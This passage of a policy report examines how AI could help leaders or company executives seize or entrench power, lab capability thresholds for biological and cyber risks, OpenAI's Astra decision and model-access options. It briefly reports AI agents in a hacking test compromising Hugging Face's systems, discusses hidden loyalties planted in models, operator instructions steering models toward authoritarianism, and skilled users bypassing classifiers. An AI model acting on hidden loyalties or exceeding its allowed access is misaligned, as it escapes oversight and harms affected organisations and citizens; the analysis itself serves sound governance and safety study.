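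The conclusion depends on different assumptions in each case. Open loyalty is dangerous only after a state has handed much of its armed force to machines. A legislature could forbid that handover or require the machines to obey the law over any commander. A hidden loyalty has to go undetected in testing by everyone who has a reason to look for it. Exclusive access requires a lead that is large and lasts long enough to use. The best released models lead open-weight ones by about three months, which might be decisive if AI were improving itself very quickly but would otherwise give little advantage.

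The argument also concerns AI that is more capable than human experts across the board, so the evidence so far can't confirm it. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes existing work on people who use AI to seek power, including *AI-Enabled Coups*, as largely theoretical.

A leader who tries this also takes a risk, because replacing officers with AI removes the people who could check whether the AI is following orders. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* makes the related point that AI strengthens a ruler's means of coercion but makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them. This might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then end up with the power that the leader was trying to take.

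### Slower routes

Leaders already in office now weaken democracies more often than coups do, according to research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*. They expand their own powers step by step, and they may have a majority and court approval for each change. There may never be a day when somebody plainly breaks the law, as there usually is in a coup.

AI can help people in power abuse it even if the AI is far less capable than *AI-Enabled Coups* assumes. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, worries about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning AI tax inspectors who would not leak, resign or report wrongdoing if a government told them to pursue its opponents. If a government wanted to examine the finances of 20,000 opposition donors, and each took a human inspector two days, the work would occupy about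 180 inspectors for a year. If each inspector had a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, the chance that nobody did would be 16 percent. If AI did the reading and only ten officials, each with the same 1 percent chance, approved the results, it would be 90 percent. Each audit might also be legal, so that the only abuse would be the choice of targets.

Barak gives two reasons why the law may not prevent this. Legislators wrote the limits on government power without anticipating what AI can do, such as identify anonymous people. And the executive has adopted AI faster than legislatures and courts, which may therefore be unable to keep up with it.

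Entrenchment can also reinforce itself. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies produced 48.6 percent more software products within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest. They also wrote more software for commercial customers and became three times as likely to start exporting. The government's purchases thus helped pay for better versions of the tools it was buying. China was already an authoritarian state, so this is evidence about how AI helps a regime stay in power rather than how someone might overthrow a democracy.

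### Four questions about a leader

Uplift trials reveal little about these threats, so an assessor should take a specific plan and answer four questions about it, first for the leader without the AI system and then with it.

1. **Who is authorized to use the system?** Include anyone who can change its instructions, retrain it or obtain a version without safeguards.
2. **Whose consent does the leader still need?** List the tasks in the plan and the people who do them. Note who could refuse, and how quickly the leader could replace them.
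3. **Who would notice?** Find out who can read the records of use, whether they answer to the leader, and whom they could tell.
4. **Could anybody reverse the gain?** Name the people who would do it and estimate how long they would take.

The table applies the questions to two invented plans. In one, a president wants to use AI against opponents and stay in office after losing an election. In the other, the chief executive of an AI company wants to take control of a country.

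| | President | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized users | Officials and officers under the president's command | The executive and senior staff, perhaps including for unreleased models |
| Consent still needed | Legislators for money, judges for warrants, officers to act, the AI supplier | Engineers, security staff, the board, data center owners, and whoever commands the soldiers |
| Who would notice | Inspectors, opposition legislators and the press, unless secrecy rules keep them out | Employees who can read the logs, and outsiders if the company has to admit them |
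| Who could reverse it | Courts and voters, while officials still obey them | The board at first, then the state |

Because soldiers and officials already take orders from the president, AI has to replace only those who would refuse an illegal one. The assessor should focus on the second row and count the people the AI system would make unnecessary. For the executive, the assessor should ask how a company without soldiers could overcome a state that has them. A plausible answer must involve hidden loyalties in systems the state uses, or a capability the state can't match. If the assessor can't find one, the company coup remains below the threshold, however rich the executive is.

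The state can stop a company executive, and the company can refuse to supply the president. If the president and the executive work together, both checks disappear, so an assessor who studies them separately may underestimate the threat.

Answering the fourth question takes more than listing institutions. States have long divided their armed forces so that no commander controls all of them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies this idea to computing and notes that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Suppose a country could stop its president in three ways: police could enforce a court order, the treasury could cut off funds, or the AI supplier could suspend its service. To block all three, the president would have to win over the police, the treasury and the supplier. But if the police and the treasury both run on that supplier's AI, control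 of the supplier may be enough to block all three, even though the country still has three separate checks on paper.

### Do refusals help when the user is authorized?

Shlegeris argued that refusals and security do little against leaders who are authorized to use a system and can order changes to it. A participant in the same discussion replied that refusals could still be useful against an executive. If the company's everyday model refuses to help plan a coup and is hard to trick, the executive needs a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, which developers have for testing. The company can require two people from different departments to approve each use of that version, keep a record that the executive can't delete, and notify the board. The executive then has to involve other people or leave evidence. If the everyday model helped with anything, the company could get the same protection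 only by restricting the executive's ordinary work with AI, which would be a heavy burden.

When an AI model refuses a government agency's requests, people outside the agency may learn of them and can decline to help. This has already happened for innocent reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic and its partners learned of the problem and arranged access suited to the agency's work, but they could have declined.

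Requiring approval for requests for less restricted models is a safeguard against a leader only if the approval procedure is independent of that leader. A leader who appoints all the approvers can get the approval or abolish the procedure. A government may also receive less restricted models routinely, in which case a request for one raises no alarm.

The leader may not even need another version. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian tendencies in language models, found that these tendencies became much stronger when an operator gave a model authoritarian standing instructions. Only two of 17 models withstood the instructions. Operators routinely write standing instructions when they set up an AI system, so doing so would not raise suspicion.

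Many abuses also consist of requests that look ordinary. The participant who defended refusals conceded that they are nearly useless when people in power do what they normally do, such as watching dissidents more closely. He thought security against insiders was no better in those cases. A request to match names in two databases gives a model no way to distinguish a search for tax cheats from a search for people who attended a protest. Refusals are therefore a useful check on flagrant plots inside a company with independent procedures, but they do little to prevent gradual abuse by a government.

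### How models respond to requests for power

Even a good procedure depends on the model refusing. Martorell and colleagues tested this by sending 576 written requests to 12 American and 12 Chinese models. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests from users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 percent from users who wanted another party to lose power, and 23.6 percent from users who wanted to take power for themselves. They refused 13.8 percent of attempts to take power from an individual and 41.3 percent of attempts to take it from a society. Even when the target was a society, they gave at least some useful help in most cases.

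These figures don't show how often models would assist a coup. A request counted as a power grab if the user would gain what somebody else lost, so the user might only want a promotion that displaces their boss. The requests also left out the means, so the user never asked for anything plainly illegal. A model that refused them all couldn't help people with ordinary ambitions. The researchers sent single messages and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed how often the models refused.

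Each request described a user with little standing, an established position or a dominant one. When Martorell and colleagues pooled all three types of request, models refused more often as the user's standing rose, but there was no detectable difference within any one type. If models refused 10 percent of requests from the weakest users, the pooled estimate implies they would refuse about 17 percent from dominant ones. A user's existing power therefore has some effect on whether models refuse, but not much.

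When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model refused to help with a power grab roughly doubled. This could slow down a leader who uses AI agents in place of officials, as long as the agents disclose that they are AI.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested requests closer to a government's needs, such as designs for camera networks and code for face recognition. Between March and May 2026, ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of 55 plain requests. The requests weren't meant to be representative, and an ordinary engineer could have made some of them. The study also doesn't show that a government gained anything, because governments have their own engineers.

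Real cases have become public when officials or their contractors used a foreign company's product. Hussain cites OpenAI's report that in February 2025 it banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool meant to monitor social media for human rights demonstrations and report them to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could act because it could see the accounts and did not have to obey their users.

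### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested whether an AI supplier can refuse its own government. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon with special versions of Claude for national security work since March 2025. That fall, the Pentagon told the company to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance AI allows, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

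On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defense work, or to use an emergency production law to force it to provide the service. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

The four questions have fairly clear answers in the court's account of the facts. The Pentagon's staff were authorized users. They needed Anthropic's consent only in the sense that a contract limited what they could do. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the models. A safeguard gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the safeguard couldn't block anything. If the Pentagon had broken the contract, Anthropic would have had to find out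 from someone else.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the law on supply chain risks. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but said the Pentagon was free to buy AI elsewhere. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

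The other court was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend a parallel designation while the case went on, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

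On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, but it did not overturn the California ruling because the two rulings concern different laws.

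On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

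The dispute was about the terms of a contract, so it isn't evidence that the Pentagon was spying on Americans or planned to. The government also had a serious argument. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and nobody elected Anthropic. A company that could decide which lawful military operations go ahead would itself hold a lot of unaccountable power. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said his company didn't have to supply a product for every purpose.

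For an assessor, the most important fact may be Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. One supplier's refusal doesn't prevent a use if another will agree to it. But Anthropic's refusal to accept the clause did make the demand public and give judges something to rule on.

### Checks on leaders and their weaknesses

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI companies set and enforce rules against misuse by insiders, look for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. It asks governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

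Buying from several suppliers protects a state against a company that has built a hidden loyalty into its AI, because the other systems would not share it. But it also makes it easier for the government to drop a supplier that objects, as the Pentagon dispute shows. To check a president as well as a company executive, a law would have to impose the same limits on every supplier, so that the government gained nothing by switching.

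A company could publish what its unreleased models can do, who has access to them and what rules they follow. A government could publish similar information about its own uses of AI, but it would keep the most sensitive uses secret, and those are the most likely to help someone abuse power. Publication also achieves little if the people who read about a problem have no power to act.

Outside auditors can demand to see what a company doesn't publish. They need access to the training process and to the model in use, since an executive could show them a clean model and deploy another. They also need protection from the people they audit. If they find no hidden loyalty in a model, that is weak evidence that none exists unless they have shown they can find loyalties planted as a test.

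When authority is split, no one person can retrain a model, approve its use and also delete the records. This slows decisions, which is a real objection during a cyberattack or a war. Leaders can also get around the rule by filling all the positions with allies, so the people who share the authority should owe their jobs to different institutions.

Developers can also write limits into a model's behavior. Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic says its models should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. Barak shares the aim but thinks that relying on a model's character is "doomed to fail". A model in a classified facility has only the information its operators give it and can't use the news to check whether an order is part of a power grab. Military users will want predictable systems, so developers will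 face pressure to remove refusals. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for a company to build an AI that leaks state secrets whenever it disapproves of a policy.

His objection is convincing against treating the model as the last line of defense, but much less convincing against simple refusals. A model can refuse an order to fire on a crowd without leaking anything or understanding the political situation.

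Barak would rather use AI to strengthen the people who supervise governments. An AI monitor could read every document an agency produces, so officials couldn't hide misconduct in paperwork. Its operators could let it see more secrets than they would show a human inspector, because they can erase its memory afterwards. He wants legislatures, courts, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too. But the executive usually controls the documents and could withhold them from the monitor. A human must also receive the monitor's findings and be willing and able to act on them.

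### Are existing institutions enough?

Some people doubt that AI calls for special measures against leaders, because democracies already have elections, courts and a free press. These institutions have survived earlier technologies that strengthened governments, such as the telephone tap and the computer database. Barak argues similarly about economic power. If AI made most voters poorer and a few people immensely rich, he argues, a democratic government would have to respond, because voters in both American parties already dislike AI and few politicians truly believe in leaving everything to the market. But he limits this argument to countries that remain democratic, and he thinks authoritarian government is a very real danger.

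*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states depend on fear, but they can't imprison or intimidate an AI agent that breaks the law. They would also face more citizens who resent losing their jobs to AI. The Chinese evidence points the other way, because police with more face recognition faced less unrest. But that evidence predates AI agents that could do much on their own, so it can't refute a prediction about the long run. Even if the prediction is right, people living under such a regime might wait decades for it to weaken.

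The California ruling gives good reason for confidence in institutions. A judge examined the government's reasons, found them inadequate and ruled against a sitting president. But the ruling took six months, and a few weeks later another court reached a different result under a different law. Whether such rulings can restrain a leader depends on what the leader could do with AI before the court rules, and on whether officials would still carry out a judgment the leader wanted them to ignore.

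The long record of stable democracies comes entirely from a period in which leaders needed large numbers of people, so it can't show whether the institutions would work as well if leaders no longer needed them. Someone who relies on that record should be able to say which officials, soldiers and engineers a leader will still need in ten years, and why AI won't have replaced them.

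## How to set capability thresholds for different actors

Courts and legislatures usually deal with an AI model after its release, so the company that built it makes the first decision about its dangers. The leading companies have published rules for that decision based on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of model ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

To set a capability threshold, a company describes how someone could use AI to cause a particular harm and works out the least a model would have to be able to do to make that possible. It then tests new models for that ability and releases any that have it only with safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety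 Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds". A model that reaches one of these may reach the capability threshold itself before the next full assessment.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the harm was not possible with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". This test covers both enablement (a new actor) and enhancement (a new scale or cost), but OpenAI's capability thresholds are narrower than the test.

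### Who the biological thresholds cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying version 2 of its framework, from April 2025.

| Threshold | Actor | What the AI does | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Gives meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
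| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one by itself | Not stated |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Replaces a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
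| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

A fixed baseline prevents danger from building up unnoticed. Suppose a company considers a ten-point rise in novices' success rate dangerous, and each new model adds three points. If the company compares each model only with the previous one, no release crosses the threshold, even though the fourth is twelve points above the 2021 baseline. A baseline that includes older models measures only what a single new model adds.

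Google DeepMind partly gives up this protection when it decides whether to release a model. It may count the risk as low if another company's public model is just as capable and less well guarded, because its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is correct for a single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Anthropic also allows this kind of argument, but its board and an independent trust must approve any risk report in which it plays a major role.

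The companies also sort people differently, with OpenAI and Anthropic defining their lower thresholds by training and Google DeepMind defining its threshold by resources. Zhang's radicalized microbiologist, who has graduate training and less than $1,000, counts as a low-resourced actor for Google DeepMind. But he isn't a novice, so helping him make a known virus doesn't meet OpenAI's High level. It doesn't meet Critical either, because the virus isn't new. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, puts a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier.

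This gap could matter a good deal. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, people with biology doctorates account for 76 percent of the risk without AI. If an AI system doubled their success rate and helped nobody else, the total risk would rise by about three quarters, but the system would not cross OpenAI's High threshold. A successor would probably soon help novices too, and the safeguards meant for novices would then also hinder biologists. But trained people are likely to benefit first, so those safeguards could come too late to hinder them.

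### How Anthropic's threshold for new weapons moved

Anthropic has changed the actor in its higher biological threshold more than once. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), a threshold added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as rewritten in February 2026, gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example instead. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help such teams cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19.

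Version 3.3, from 26 May, replaced this with the current wording, which version 3.4 did not change. A model now crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. The threshold applies to a team that has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programs. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

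Part of this change makes the threshold easier to cross, because the weapon now needs only the potential to do as much damage as Covid-19. But the required gain is much larger, because the threshold now covers only enablement, where in February it also covered enhancement. A model that halved a team's working time but left it in need of the specialist no longer qualifies, though it could have met the February definition.

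The new wording is useful because a trial could definitively test whether a model replaces a particular kind of specialist. But the threshold is a poor measure of how much AI would help a weapons program that already employs such specialists. AI might let that program develop five weapons in the time it used to need for one.

Anthropic also commits to less than it used to when a model crosses a threshold. Since February, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For new weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends that all developers make a strong case that even well-staffed attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't, because a careful company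 that paused might let careless ones take the lead.

### Hacking thresholds describe a task

The thresholds for hacking mostly don't specify who the attacker is. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Google DeepMind's threshold requires enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional severe harm, but doesn't specify who receives the uplift. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking.

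OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, is an exception. Its middle tier for hacking repeats most of the definition of High but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations".

A threshold that describes only the task makes sense at the Critical level, where the model works alone and one threshold can cover both an amateur and a state. At lower levels, the gain in capability still depends on who the user is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 revision, objects that AI may "massively boost humans" before it automates anything. The objection is slightly too strong, since OpenAI lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks and doesn't rule out others. But OpenAI gives no measure for the others, such as how many more victims a ransomware gang can attack in a week.

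Leaving out the actor also makes it harder to choose a safeguard. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for models that cross its biological threshold, partly because the people those models would help most are unlikely to be able to steal them. This overlooks that a more capable thief could steal a model and publish it. For hacking, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal the model, but recommends the same level of protection because automated defense and social adaptation could limit the damage. Thousands of reported software flaws are still unpatched, which is a reason to doubt that defenders would adapt in time.

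### How OpenAI reached "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgment.

OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out", even though that is a weaker claim than "has". It moved Astra into more isolated test environments, monitored the model's reasoning and actions for signs of danger, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new security rules. The company didn't decide that Astra had crossed the threshold until 1 September. If it had waited for that decision, it would have spent another 25 days developing the model under weaker controls.

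OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week precautionary pause in one stage of training for the company's newest models. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Astra was one reason for these precautions. Another was that AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests, not including Astra, had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

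OpenAI first gave Astra a standard test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and the model scored 100 percent. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

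This is strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't clearly match the definition, which requires success against "many" critical systems. The published examples involve one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI has never said how many systems count as "many". AISI's later finding that the model could take over its hardest simulated network supports the decision. Even so, a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that the same results didn't meet the definition.

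The safeguard was no better defined. In 2025 OpenAI had written that at the Critical level it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August it paused some training, held back a large training run until the 28th and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It released the model on 3 September with added protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Outsiders can't tell whether the company followed its rule, because the framework contained no Critical standard to compare the new controls with.

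### Too much attention to the lone attacker?

Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a TIME article, that AI safety work concentrates too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states, terrorist groups and other weapons. Making the nerve gas sarin takes entirely different steps from making a virus, so a test for one is a poor guide to the other. They also warn that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one.

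The point about weapons describes OpenAI's practice accurately. OpenAI puts biological and chemical threats in a single category, prioritizes biological tests, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. Its reason is that biological attacks could do more damage. That is a good reason to run the biological tests first, but it doesn't make their results informative about chemical threats such as nerve gas.

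Hersman and Nelson also object to systems that "only flash red for the apocalypse". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two changes since their article partly meet this objection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, and Google DeepMind has added a lower biological and chemical level for harm that is "significant but not severe". But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, points out that the company doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm.

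The criticism about actors is only partly right, because some current biological thresholds cover more than lone amateurs. OpenAI's refer to an expert, Anthropic's refer to a well-resourced team, and Google DeepMind's wording could include a terrorist group. But none of the current thresholds mentions states, since Anthropic dropped the one that did.

A developer can reply that its safeguards most affect people who are just short of being able to do harm. If a commercial model refuses to help a student, the student may have nobody else to ask. A state weapons program has its own scientists and may have its own AI, so a refusal does little to slow it down. Google DeepMind likewise expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most from AI in this field, though it presents no measurements.

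This is a good argument about where to put safeguards, but a weaker one about what to test. A developer that can't stop a state can still find out how much its model would help one, and warn the governments that have to prepare. The argument is also weak for groups in the middle. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but a similar group today would probably depend on someone else's AI model.

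Companies can't assess state weapons programs well without help, because much of the evidence is secret. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with security clearance combine governments' intelligence with companies' data on suspicious users. The government could then estimate a state program's baseline capability, and the company could measure how much its model adds.

### No threshold for concentrated power

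None of the three companies has a threshold for uses of AI that concentrate power. Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold for AI that automates research and could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". For now, it measures this only in AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic recommends controls that prevent even a company's chief executive from bypassing the company's usage rules.

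Of these thresholds, only this one would lead to controls on a chief executive. But automated research is a poor signal for abuses of power that need much less capable AI, such as mass surveillance.

The other companies' nearest thresholds concern manipulation. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind announced a threshold, which it still calls exploratory, for models that could change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale in high-stakes situations. The company also considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insider misuse at its current misuse thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions election interference and efforts to "undermine democratic processes", but has no worked-out tiers for them and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

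One obstacle is how companies define harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm only in terms of deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a leader who used AI to stay in power without killing anyone might never cause it. Another obstacle is that a model's capability is often the wrong thing to measure, because the threat depends on who uses the model and who can stop them.

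A company could instead define a threshold by use. Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that might sabotage their operators, for example, applies only if people rely heavily on the systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. A similar threshold for concentrated power could apply when an agency with powers of arrest uses AI to replace officials who could have refused an order.

### A template for a threshold statement

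A threshold should be precise enough that two assessors who test the same model against it reach the same verdict. "Significant help to threat actors" is too vague. A usable threshold has six parts, shown here with invented figures for a newcomer and an incumbent.

| Part | A trained biologist | A government with 100,000 cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person with a doctorate, less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory | A police ministry with 3,000 officers to watch the footage |
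| Baseline | The internet and the best AI models of 2023 | The same officers without AI, who can watch 8 percent |
| Task | Make a harmless stand-in for a known virus within three months | Identify everyone who attends a protest |
| Size of gain | Success rises from 20 to at least 40 percent | The ministry can watch at least half the footage without more officers |
| Evidence required | A randomized trial, with experts' judgment on the steps it leaves out | An outside audit of what the system does and which officials it replaces |
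| Safeguard triggered | Refusals and monitoring that experts have failed to get around, in place before release | Approval by a court for each use, with records the ministry can't delete |

A trial must be large enough to detect the gain. For the biologist, it would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent. A developer that can recruit only 20 people in total should state in advance what happens if the result is unclear. Treating an unclear result as crossing the threshold, as happened with Astra in August, gives the developer a reason to run a better trial, while treating it as safe makes a small trial the easiest way to avoid the safeguard.

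## How to decide who gets access

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to decide who may use it. Suppose the model is very good at finding flaws in software. If the developer gives it only to fifty large companies, a beginner who wants to hold a clinic's files for ransom can't use it. But the clinic can't use it to check its own software either, and the fifty companies gain an advantage over their smaller competitors. If the developer publishes the model instead, the clinic can use it, but no sooner than the beginner can.

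*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, describes one side of this conflict as the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which measures that keep a capability from attackers also tend to keep it from people with good uses for it. They think a restriction is most justified when misuse would do severe harm, when other measures (such as taking down harmful content or prosecuting offenders) don't work well enough alone, and when the developer can target the restriction narrowly. These conditions don't address the advantage that even a well-targeted restriction gives to whoever keeps the capability, which is the other side of the conflict.

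### From open weights to no release

With *open weights*, anyone can remove the model's refusals, so newcomers get the whole capability if they can pay for the computing. Defenders get it too, including those who can't send confidential data to an outside company. Incumbents lose exclusive access, but a state also gains a copy it can use without anyone watching. Nobody can take the weights back, but Khawam thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Thorlin argues that a series of rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models (*The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, 2026).

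A *public service with refusals* is open to any customer, but the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests and adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. A classifier can't easily tell a defender from an attacker, because both ask the model to find flaws. In Claude Fable 5, which it released in June, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The aim was that someone who found a small gap in the classifiers would reach only harmless tasks. This "safety margin" makes the model safer to sell to the public but more annoying for people who do security work. Skilled groups are also more likely than beginners to find a way past it.

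*Identity checks* make customers prove who they are. This makes it easier to trace a criminal and harder for a banned user to come back, but it doesn't reveal what a customer intends. Criminals can still buy other people's accounts, as the forum seller with $80 subscriptions showed, and a state can give its hackers genuine passports. The checks take most defenders a few minutes, though they could exclude a dissident who has good reason to stay anonymous.

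*Trusted access* gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Applicants have to show who they are and what work they do. New malicious actors would have to deceive a reviewer or take over an approved account to get these capabilities. Established security firms can meet the requirements most easily, and the developer gains the power to choose among them.

In a *release to selected defenders first*, the developer chooses which defenders get a head start before similar models spread. *Government-only use* narrows access further. The state gains a capability that courts, journalists and rival parties lack, and defenders depend on what the state chooses to share. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it.

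*No deployment* keeps the model from every outsider, but the developer's own staff still have it unless the company also stops using it internally. It also works only until somebody else builds an equally capable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Claude Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

| Option | Newcomers | Incumbents | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
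| Open weights | Get all they can afford to run | Lose exclusivity but gain a private copy | All get it, at the same time as attackers |
| Public service with refusals | Get little dangerous help unless they find a bypass | Skilled groups find bypasses more often; the developer keeps the unguarded version | Get general help but lose some security work |
| Identity checks | Risk arrest, or need someone else's account | States can supply convincing identities | Lose little, unless they need anonymity |
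| Trusted access | Have to fool a reviewer or steal an account | Established firms and the developer gain | Vetted ones get most of the capability |
| Selected defenders first | Get nothing without a theft | The developer and its chosen partners gain a lead | A few get a head start and the rest wait |
| Government only | Get nothing without a theft | The state gains the most | Depend on what the state shares |
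| No deployment | Get nothing without a theft | The developer's staff keep it | Get nothing |

A developer can combine several of these options. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model sold under two names. The public can buy it as Fable 5.2, with safeguards, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2.

### Whom the companies admitted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first users were eleven outside partners and more than forty other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings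 with others* (Babu, 2026) reported that the company changed its rules in May so that participants could warn outsiders with similar weaknesses.

Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June to about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice by how many people a major attack could affect, which the company estimated at more than 100 million for most partners. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

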